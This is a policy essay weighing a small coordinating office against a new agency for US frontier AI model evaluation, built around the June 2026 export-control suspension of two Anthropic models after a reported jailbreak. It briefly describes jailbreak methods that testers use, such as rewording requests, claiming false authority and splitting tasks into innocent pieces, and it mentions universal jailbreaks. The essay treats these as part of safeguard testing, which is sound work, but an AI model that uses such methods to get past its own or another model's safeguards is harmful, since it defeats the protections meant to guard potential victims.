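# A small coordinating body or a new large agency to oversee AI model evaluation

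## What frontier model evaluation is and who does it for the US government

Frontier model evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards work. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do most of the testing themselves. Governments also want to do some of it, preferably before a model goes on sale, because a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can help a thief as well as the bank.

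A government that wants its own tests can set up a small coordinating body to assign, combine and reconcile the work of agencies that already employ the experts. Or it can build a new operating agency that does the work itself, with its own staff, budget and legal powers. The United States has so far done neither in full. Several agencies each do part of the work, and this arrangement came under strain in June 2026, when a government order took two leading models offline worldwide.

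### One test, and the five jobs around it

One kind of evaluation tests a model's hacking ability with an exercise that security specialists call "capture the flag". The testers build a small computer network with a weakness common in real networks, and hide a short string of text (the flag) on a machine that no outsider should be able to reach. They give the model a command line and tell it to retrieve the string. Returning the right string is clear proof that the model broke in. The testers repeat the exercise because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, and they use many networks, from easy to very hard. The score is the share of networks that the model gets through.

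The score depends on how long the testers let the model work, which tools they gave it and how many tries they allowed, so a low score may only mean that they stopped sooner than a determined attacker would. It also measures only the model's ability. A model sold to the public has safeguards, meaning training and filters that should make it refuse to attack a stranger's network, and these need a different test. The testers ask for the attack and, when the model refuses, try to get around the refusal by rewording the request, claiming an authority they lack or splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces. A method that works is called a "jailbreak", and a jailbreak, not a score on a hacking test, set off the trouble in June.

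Car safety makes a useful comparison. As ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls, analyses the data, publishes it and sets national standards. One agency does nearly everything. In AI the work comes apart into five jobs, and different people can hold each of them:

1. Writing the tests. Somebody chooses the networks, the tools and the score that should cause alarm.
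2. Running them. This takes access to the model, a good deal of computing power and, for questions about weapons, staff with security clearances.
3. Judging the results. Suppose a model gets through six hard networks in ten. Whether a hospital should worry depends on what attackers can already do without the model, and on how far the hospital's network resembles the ones in the test.
4. Deciding what follows. The government might do nothing, ask for a delay, limit the model to vetted customers or forbid its release. Commercial, military and diplomatic interests come in at this point, and no test measures those.
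5. Enforcing the decision. This takes a legal power, or some leverage over the company that works as well as one.

A body's size and its authority are also separate choices, though people who argue about size often have authority in mind. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, even though it has several times the money and staff of its American counterpart. Its influence comes from the flaws it finds and its ties to the rest of the British government. A legislature could instead let a dozen officials block a model's release based on tests that other agencies ran. A small office can also have informal influence. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a career guide for technical specialists, describes the role of the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office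 of a few dozen people. The office reportedly led the drafting of the main American order on frontier models and has a consulting role at nearly every step of it.

### Two early menus of options

The question predates current models. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a May 2023 draft memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy organisation, set out three places to put a new AI authority. The memo covered high-consequence uses of AI, sector by sector, and the body it described would set the rules for identifying such uses and review individual tools brought to it. That job is quite different from testing a frontier model before release, but the institutional problem is much the same.

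According to the memo, a standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place, move faster as the technology changed, and cover gaps between existing jurisdictions. It would also be expensive, take a long time to set up, might struggle to hire, and would move regulation away from the departments that know their sectors. An office inside an existing department would be cheaper and could use that department's powers. However, the department's older mission might constrain it, or working alongside the sector agencies might make the process either cumbersome or a formality. The third option was a unit in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serves the White House directly. It would be neutral among the departments, but it could not regulate anyone itself and would have little influence over independent agencies.

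Staffing was a separate question in the memo, with four answers that could go with any of the three locations:

- a full permanent staff, which builds capacity inside government and limits conflicts of interest, at a high price;
- a small permanent core with rotating fellows from universities and companies, which keeps knowledge fresh but might make developers nervous about their intellectual property;
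- a small core with part-time contractors, cheaper again, with the same conflicts and perhaps too few hands;
- a small core with a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a laboratory that a contractor runs for a sponsoring agency, which gives more lasting expertise but may not lower the total cost.

The memo considers three locations and four staffing plans, which make twelve possible bodies, and does not choose among them. Its firmest statement about power is that the White House unit would have limited power. That limit comes from the unit's location, so hiring five hundred people would not remove it.

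In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for overseeing frontier models. It focused on extreme risks from models that could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The senators listed three possible overseers but did not choose among them: a new interagency coordinating body, an existing department such as Commerce or Energy, or a new agency. In the summer of 2026 the government still tested models under presidential directives and voluntary agreements, and no statute set out the duties of its testing centre.

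### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

The US AI Safety Institute was set up to help the government evaluate and understand frontier AI systems, and has since been renamed twice. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) traces the institute to President Biden's executive order on AI of autumn 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 but kept the institute, and in June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits an order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton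 (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

The centre has relied on voluntary agreements with companies under all three of its names. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. In May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release, as well as other research. It said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has also tested foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4.

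The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the later agreements in the same month they were announced, and gave no reason. Of the five jobs, the centre does three on about $10 million a year. It writes tests, runs them and judges the results, but does not decide what follows or enforce anything.

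### What the June 2026 directives hand out

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about cyber attack and defence, but its third section covers frontier models and gives the lead to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is the Department of War's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and CISA defends civilian government networks. The Treasury was new to AI policy, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken up AI's danger to banks. The order gave the three bodies 60 days to produce two things.

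The first was a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models, meaning a fixed set of tests and a way of scoring them. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is classified, the public can't see the tests or the threshold, and developers learn of the assessments "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill at hacking would fall outside the category.

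The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War. The sentence giving the director this role is loosely drafted, and could refer to setting the threshold, ruling on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official then sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. If the director only rules on particular models, the objection is only slightly weaker, because the NSA would still help write the test its director uses to judge them.

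The second product was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The company can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30 days run before the model goes to those partners, not before its general release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry had pressed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The same analysis shows that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the chain of consultation.

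The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service lists voluntary participation among the possible gaps, along with criteria that might cover too few models and a window that might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking work will have.

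Three days later, the White House issued a companion document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use themselves. It gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems. It also directed the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, where friendly testers attack a system to find its weak points. The NSA therefore has two roles. It assesses how dangerous a model would be if misused, under the order, and helps to establish whether a model is dependable enough for government use, under the memorandum. These roles may conflict, because an agency that badly wants to use a model may not be the ideal judge of whether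 others should have it.

| Body | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Co-develops the benchmark and the voluntary framework; its director makes the determination | Partnerships with developers; test methods for national security systems |
| Treasury | Co-develops both; leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates the patches | Helps with a joint strategy on AI risk |
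| CISA | Co-develops both; issues binding security directives to civilian agencies; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | No task by name; its parent department helps with the joint strategy |
| Energy Department | No task | Applies AI to national security missions; helps plan secure computing and a test range; joins the partnerships with developers |
| NIST, the parent of CAISSI | Consultation on the benchmark and framework | No task |

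The last two rows are surprising. The Energy Department owns the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Horizon considers them a plausible place for classified evaluations if the Commerce centre shrinks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already named Energy in mid-2025 as one department that could take on work on those weapons risks. Yet the order on frontier models concentrates on cyber and so gives the department no task. Commerce, whose centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, has a consulting role in one document and isn't mentioned in the other. OpenAI and others in the industry argued publicly for giving it a larger role. CISA took on a leading role after losing about a third of its staff in a year.

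### The eighteen days in June

The administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Ten days later, it required a licence for two models under a different law.

The models were Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after it sought limits on military use of its models. Rasser (2026) describes what happened next in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to jailbreak the models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Bessent at the Treasury, and about a day of hurried discussion followed.

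On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company understood the cause to be a method of bypassing the safeguards. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

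The directive's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had until then dealt mostly with AI hardware such as chips. It is unsettled whether the rules cover a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server, because the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court over the directive on 23 June. The order of 2 June offered no protection, because its disclaimer covers only powers that might arise from its own section on frontier models and leaves powers under older statutes unchanged.

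The government restored access piecemeal. Chris Fall, who then led the testing centre, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House's first response. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before the end of the month. According to DW, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

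On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the company had first agreed to security commitments. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick's public explanation that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that doesn't specify any test or result. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says users got the models back on 1 July.

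The Commerce Department, which also contains the testing centre, formally made these decisions, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick himself. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the blocked model only days before it went offline. Those tests appear to have made little difference to the outcome.

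That account deserves some caution because it relies on other outlets' reporting and on unnamed sources. The centre's results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported or weakened Amazon's finding. The centre was also not the only possible source of technical advice, since Cybersecurity News (2026) attributes the original concern to reviewers at the NSA as well as to Amazon executives. But nearly six weeks after the letter, Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had checked the jailbreak claim.

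The five jobs were done unevenly in this episode. A private company ran the test that counted. The judging took about a day, out of public view. Cabinet officers and White House staff made the decision, and enforcement took effect worldwide almost at once. In June the government had both power and testers, but no rule required the people with the power to hear from the testers first. Rasser concludes that Congress should create a security review agency by statute, with its own emergency powers. The same facts could also support a much more modest change, guaranteeing the existing centre a hearing, and the episode alone cannot show which would have worked better.

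### Since the summer

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it uses or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). By 10 September the White House had still published nothing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, describes the NSA as taking a key role in the programme and reports that the deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

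The testing centre does have a place in the framework. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that CAISSI plays a role in testing models before deployment, a larger role than the consultation mentioned in the order would suggest. The article, dated 12 October, also cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, where an official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. That month Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force and of coordinating AI policy across the government. The unpublished framework may or may not specify how the force, the NSA and the centre divide the five jobs.

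## The case for a small coordinating body

The people who know most about the harm a frontier model could do already work for the government, but they are spread across the NSA, the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, and CISA, which works with the hospitals and water utilities that an attacker might target. Much of what they know is classified, and a security clearance gives a person access only to what a particular job requires. On this view, the government already has the experts but lacks someone to bring the same model to all of them and interpret what they find.

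A new agency would face the same obstacles. It would have to borrow the experts, which would make it a larger coordinating body, or hire them away, which would erode their expertise over time. A weapons scientist can tell whether a model's answer would really help a bomb-maker because that scientist works on weapons all year. Testing models might take up only a few weeks of that time. After ten years of only testing models, the same scientist would know a lot about them but would have lost some of the weapons knowledge needed to judge their answers.

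Supporters also say a small office is quicker to set up and easier to correct. A president can create one by memorandum and change it the same way, which matters because the main worry may shift from hacking in 2026 to biology in 2027. A small office also would not need to take over banks from bank regulators or medicines from the drug regulator.

### Who wants one, and for what

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, advised against creating "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommended that existing regulators handle AI applications in their own sectors, alongside industry-led standards. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* dates the document to 20 March and notes that it goes further than the administration's earlier strategy papers because it asks Congress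 to legislate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed the advice on regulators in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*. The White House also asked Congress to stop the states from regulating AI development. If Congress followed both recommendations, only existing federal agencies, if any, would oversee how companies develop models.

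The White House's advice applies only to bodies that make rules, so Congress could follow it fully and still build a testing agency with a thousand staff. In the same framework, the White House also asked Congress to make sure that the "appropriate agencies" in national security have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. That would leave the capacity spread across several agencies, and the White House did not name anyone in the framework to combine their results.

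Scott Wallsten, an economist, complains in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* that the framework does not address frontier model evaluation. That is slightly too strong, since the framework has a line about national security agencies. Wallsten makes a better point in complaining more broadly that separate groups of officials decide export controls, Pentagon purchases and data centre permits, and that nothing connects their decisions. A coordinating body is one obvious answer, although Wallsten's own is an independent research institution.

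At a hearing covered by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the Commerce centre's evaluations essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". If the centre found a reliable way to measure how often a model invents facts, for example, sectoral regulators would not have to develop their own test. The drug regulator could use the centre's test on software that advises doctors, a bank regulator could use it on software that advises borrowers, and each could set the score its sector needs.

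Obernolte wants Congress to write the centre into law, and told the hearing that it is unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency. He is therefore seeking the permanence that other supporters of a small office want to avoid. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the same hearing that the centre should be written into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which would leave somebody else to run most of the tests.

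Oversight by sector regulators leaves a gap because a frontier model does not belong to any one sector before its release. The same model will draft contracts, write code and explain laboratory methods. The customers who worry the NSA are thieves and foreign spies, whom no sector regulator supervises. Tools for bank regulators help them oversee a bank's use of the model but do little about misuse by a thief.

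### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

The most detailed proposal starts from that gap. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body where the government and the frontier companies would share classified and commercially sensitive information about misuse. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and is now at the research organisation GovAI. She argues that government and industry had no shared facts during the June episode and made up the rules as they went.

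She describes a company that can see a customer asking suspicious questions about a virus but can't tell whether they match what a foreign weapons programme is trying to learn. An intelligence agency may know what the programme is after, but it can't see the customer. Talking to each other is legally risky, because export-control rules forbid passing on information that could help someone build a weapon. A company that reports an alarming finding through the wrong channel may face civil or criminal penalties. Companies that compare notes with each other may also run into antitrust law.

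Hersman's center would give them a lawful channel. It would employ a small core of cleared experts and borrow others from agencies and companies. It would write risk assessments, take reports of suspicious behaviour, and work with government partners on classified evaluations of frontier models. Its analysts would also write "tear line" versions of secret reports, which leave out the most sensitive parts so that people with lower clearances can read them. A firewall would prevent regulators and police from using the information companies share to punish those companies. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. Hersman points to the National Counterterrorism Center as an existing model.

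One of her priorities is "filling gaps, not overall centralization." The center would start with biology, where she expects the next alarm and where, unlike in cyber, government and industry have no established channel. It would leave unclassified testing to the Commerce center and ordinary cyber incidents to the groups that already share information about them.

Hersman's proposed center would be much more than a committee, because it would need secure rooms, classified computers and clearances, which take time and money. She accepts that clearing company staff will stay slow and that the cleared group will stay small. She leaves open which agency would house the center and gives no headcount or budget. Her preference for a practical stopgap over an ideal body is reasonable, but parts of the stopgap, such as protection from export-control law, may require an act of Congress.

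### What a coordinator can be given

A small office has no laboratory to speak of, so almost everything it achieves depends on getting other people to act. Six instruments help.

The most obvious power for a coordinating body is the power to assign tasks. A president can give an office this power by order, but an order like the one signed in June leaves intact any authority the law gives an agency or its head. The June order also has no coordinator, since none of its three lead agencies can instruct the other two.

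Deadlines make a task harder to forget. On the first working day after the June order's 60 days ran out, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was finished. But a deadline only gets a document written, and the public could not read this one.

A coordinating office can have a say over budgets either by reviewing what other agencies ask Congress for or by having its own money to pay for their work. Having its own money is more useful when the office needs a test next week. An agency asked to run the test without extra funding may have to take staff off a project it has already promised to finish, but a transfer of funds lets it pay for the extra hours.

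Detailees are employees whom one agency lends to another, usually while still paying them. They bring their clearances and know whom to contact at their home agency. But they also know that their home agency will decide their next promotion, and a short-staffed agency may lend the people it can most easily spare. Hersman suggests joint duty assignments, which make a posting elsewhere part of an official's normal career, and a reserve of experts vetted in advance.

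A coordinating body needs a right to information from companies as well as agencies. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) find such a right in the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president survey companies to learn what the country's industrial base can do. Frazier and Rozenshtein would use it every quarter to ask frontier companies about their best models, including those used only by the companies' own staff. Section 708 lets the president arrange voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that join a defence against antitrust suits. If the president delegated these powers to a coordinator, it could learn of a dangerous model before the developer disclosed it voluntarily.

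Access to the president matters when the head of an agency refuses a coordinator's request, because without it the coordinator can only persuade. But a chief of staff who has to settle every dispute over a testing slot will soon want to replace the coordinator, so the coordinator can't use that access every week.

### Two American attempts

The Commerce centre, under its first name, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce (TRAINS) on 20 November 2024. The Department of Energy (2024) said the taskforce included experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) reported that the Pentagon's members included its Chief Digital and AI Office. PNNL (2024), an Energy Department laboratory, said it was one of ten national laboratories that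 joined. According to SIIA, a software trade association, the taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Commerce centre chaired the taskforce, which brought together nearly all the people whom supporters of a coordinating body want it to coordinate.

On paper, TRAINS is well supplied with people and equipment. According to MeriTalk, its members agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, and to work together on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming. But members can decline to lend them. The chair is a unit of a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, several levels below the president, and it cannot give orders to the NSA.

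The TRAINS taskforce has still grown, and NIST said in May 2026 that it included more than ten agencies. That is decent evidence that agencies find it worth attending, but weaker evidence that it could get a busy NSA team's help at short notice. The June order does not mention TRAINS, although ten national laboratories had signed up to test frontier models.

The legal basis of the TRAINS taskforce shows the drawback of being easy to change. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, a law firm's note, explains that TRAINS was meant to carry out President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. The taskforce followed the memorandum within weeks, which supports the claim that a small body can be set up quickly. In June 2026 Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster,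 protect models from China* reports. Agencies can still meet, but the directive that gave them a reason to start is no longer in force.

The Super Intelligence Force has the opposite strengths. Trump announced it on social media on 4 October 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026), it will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and protect the public's interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence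 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force met and adopted its charter eleven days after the announcement. Stan (2026) adds in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, which would end in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber, biological and control risks. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton will run a working group with the National Cyber Director on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September.

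The Force has ample access to the president and a deadline, and it has begun to receive information. A charter that members adopt for themselves can't give them legal power over anyone, and the announcement came with no staff or budget. The Force's power comes from its members' other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Kupor could make it easier to move specialists between departments. But none of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Energy, which between them have the government's most experienced model testers and its weapons laboratories. The Force is also responsible for all of AI policy, so testing any one model competes with everything else on its agenda.

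The Force has the authority that TRAINS lacks, but it doesn't have TRAINS's experts. Joining the two would produce something close to the coordinator supporters describe, and would take a presidential memorandum rather than an act of Congress.

### Thirty days with one model

How well such an office would work depends on details that arguments about structure tend to leave out, so the example below follows one model through the process. Its durations and staff numbers are illustrative, except for the 30-day window, which comes from the June order.

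Suppose the office has 60 people: 20 who understand model testing, 20 detailees from the agencies, and 20 who handle agreements, security, law and management. Suppose also that five companies each submit three models a year, and each model has a 30-day testing window. That makes 450 days of testing a year, so on average slightly more than one model is being tested at any time. But companies like to release models when their rivals do, so there may be three in a busy month. Each model would then get about 20 staff, enough to organise and check tests but not to run them all.

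The NSA, which has already decided that the model counts as covered, now runs the hacking tests. CISA judges what the results would mean for a hospital or a water utility. An Energy Department laboratory tests whether the model would help somebody make a biological weapon. The order's benchmark covers only cyber, but the company has agreed to this test as well. The laboratory's questions are secret because they reveal which steps in making a weapon the government thinks are hardest, so its staff can't type them into a company's website. They need a copy of the model on a classified computer, and the company has to trust them with it.

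The table compares an office that must arrange everything from scratch with one that already has a signed agreement, the power to assign tasks, its own money and an approved computer.

| Step | Arranged afresh | Arranged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Company and office agree terms and open accounts | Days 1–3 | Day 1 |
| NSA finds a team | Days 4–7 | Day 2 |
| NSA runs hacking tests | Days 8–17 | Days 3–12 |
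| CISA judges the effect on hospitals and utilities | Days 18–22 | Days 13–17 |
| Laboratory receives funds and finds a team | Days 4–8 | Day 2 |
| Laboratory installs the model on a classified computer | Days 9–13 | Days 3–4 |
| Laboratory runs biology tests | Days 14–23 | Days 5–14 |
| Office combines the results | Days 24–26 | Days 18–20 |
| Office writes a version that the company may read | Days 27–28 | Days 21–22 |
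| Time left for a fix and a retest | 2 days | 8 days |

The NSA and the laboratory each spend ten days testing in both columns. In the left-hand column, the laboratory spends another ten days getting ready, and the company hears about a problem two days before the window closes. If a fix and a retest take five days, the office in the left-hand column has found the flaw too late to do much about it, while the office in the right-hand column has three days to spare.

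With advance preparation, the laboratory finishes nine days sooner, but the office finishes only six days sooner because it then has to wait for CISA. A coordinator can work only as fast as the slowest agency it borrows from, and CISA is short of staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein put CISA's losses at about 1,000 employees, compared with a plan to hire a little over 300. If CISA needed 12 days for its part instead of five, the office would not deliver its findings until day 29, even with advance preparation. Stronger powers over CISA wouldn't help much, because CISA would still have too few analysts.

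Suppose two agencies disagree. The model gets through six of the NSA's ten hard networks, and the NSA wants to delay its release. CISA replies that the networks look nothing like a hospital's, that criminals can already break into most hospitals with cheaper tools, and that a delay would keep the model from people who could use it to find and fix security holes.

Part of this dispute is factual. The office can ask the NSA to rerun the tests on networks that CISA has built to resemble a hospital's, which might take four days. The well-prepared office has eight days left, but the company's fix and retest need five, so there isn't time to do these and the NSA's tests one after the other. The office could do both at once, but the NSA would then be testing the old version of the model. The office that arranged everything from scratch has no time for either.

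The rest of the dispute is about how much risk to accept, and more testing won't settle it. The June order lets the NSA's director decide whether a model is covered, but gives nobody the job of deciding whether to delay a covered model's release. On day 31 the company may give the model to its chosen partners whatever the agencies think, so an unresolved disagreement doesn't stop the release.

Some supporters of coordination would accept that outcome, since perhaps the government isn't justified in delaying a model when two expert agencies can't agree that it is dangerous. Others would want a named official to decide by, say, day 28, after reading each agency's original findings rather than a compromise text. That official would probably sit in the White House and face the same commercial and political pressures as in June. Unlike in June, though, the official would have test results and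 a written objection before deciding. That is worth having, and the government could arrange it without building a new agency.

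## The case for a new large agency

A coordinating office relies on developers to share their models voluntarily and on other agencies to lend it staff. Supporters of a new agency doubt that either will last, because companies that expect a bad result have the most reason not to take part, and agencies will recall their staff when they have emergencies of their own.

Most of the agencies that hold the expertise have another main job, such as intercepting foreign communications or looking after nuclear warheads. If foreign hackers break into a federal department the week a new model arrives, CISA's analysts will understandably drop the model to deal with the break-in. The Commerce Department's testing centre is the exception, because evaluating models is most of its work. But no statute protects the centre, so a future Commerce Secretary could give it other duties or let it shrink.

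Access to the models is just as insecure. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that developers can quit voluntary testing at any time, which the country would not accept from the makers of medicines or nuclear reactors. Voluntary access may also make the tester less critical, because an office that publishes a harsh report has to ask the same company for access to its next model.

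Sexton also complains of unequal treatment. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5, yet only Fable 5 went offline in June over a jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before its launch and published the result, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The two flaws may have differed in seriousness, and OpenAI may have fixed its own in time. But without a common test, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had a good reason to treat the companies differently.

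A new agency would also have a named head. Without one, a congressional committee that wanted to know why Fable 5 went offline would have had to question the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, each of whom could say the others were responsible. Supporters add that an agency with its own budget could hire many testers and keep them on the same work for years.

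### From the 2023 proposals to the current bill

The idea became prominent on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred regulating particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would outmanoeuvre a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

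That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework for a law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit the companies, and its staff would follow strict rules on conflicts of interest.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), the two senators' current bill, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme instead of creating that body. Developers of the largest models would have to take part, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend a new agency, a new office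 in an existing one, or more funding. The programme would also draw up options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. Hawley and Blumenthal have therefore postponed the choice of institution they made in 2023 until there are test results to base it on.

They were still pressing for a vote in September 2026. Their letter to congressional leaders cites swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites and concludes that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

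OpenAI has moved in the same direction as the senators and now supports compulsory testing without the licence or the new agency. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) goes through provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. The law would require a strengthened Commerce Department centre to test models before release. The centre could not block a model, however, and a developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline.

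Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a tougher plan, modelled on aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. By October the company was circulating a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges this draft weaker than the main House bill. Anthropic's draft might also make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

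### Who wants a freestanding agency now

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who led President Obama's White House office for reviewing federal regulations, makes the clearest current call for a new agency. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a body with about five members, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would investigate companies, require reports from them, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein calls his notes tentative and is unsure whether the commission should license models at all.

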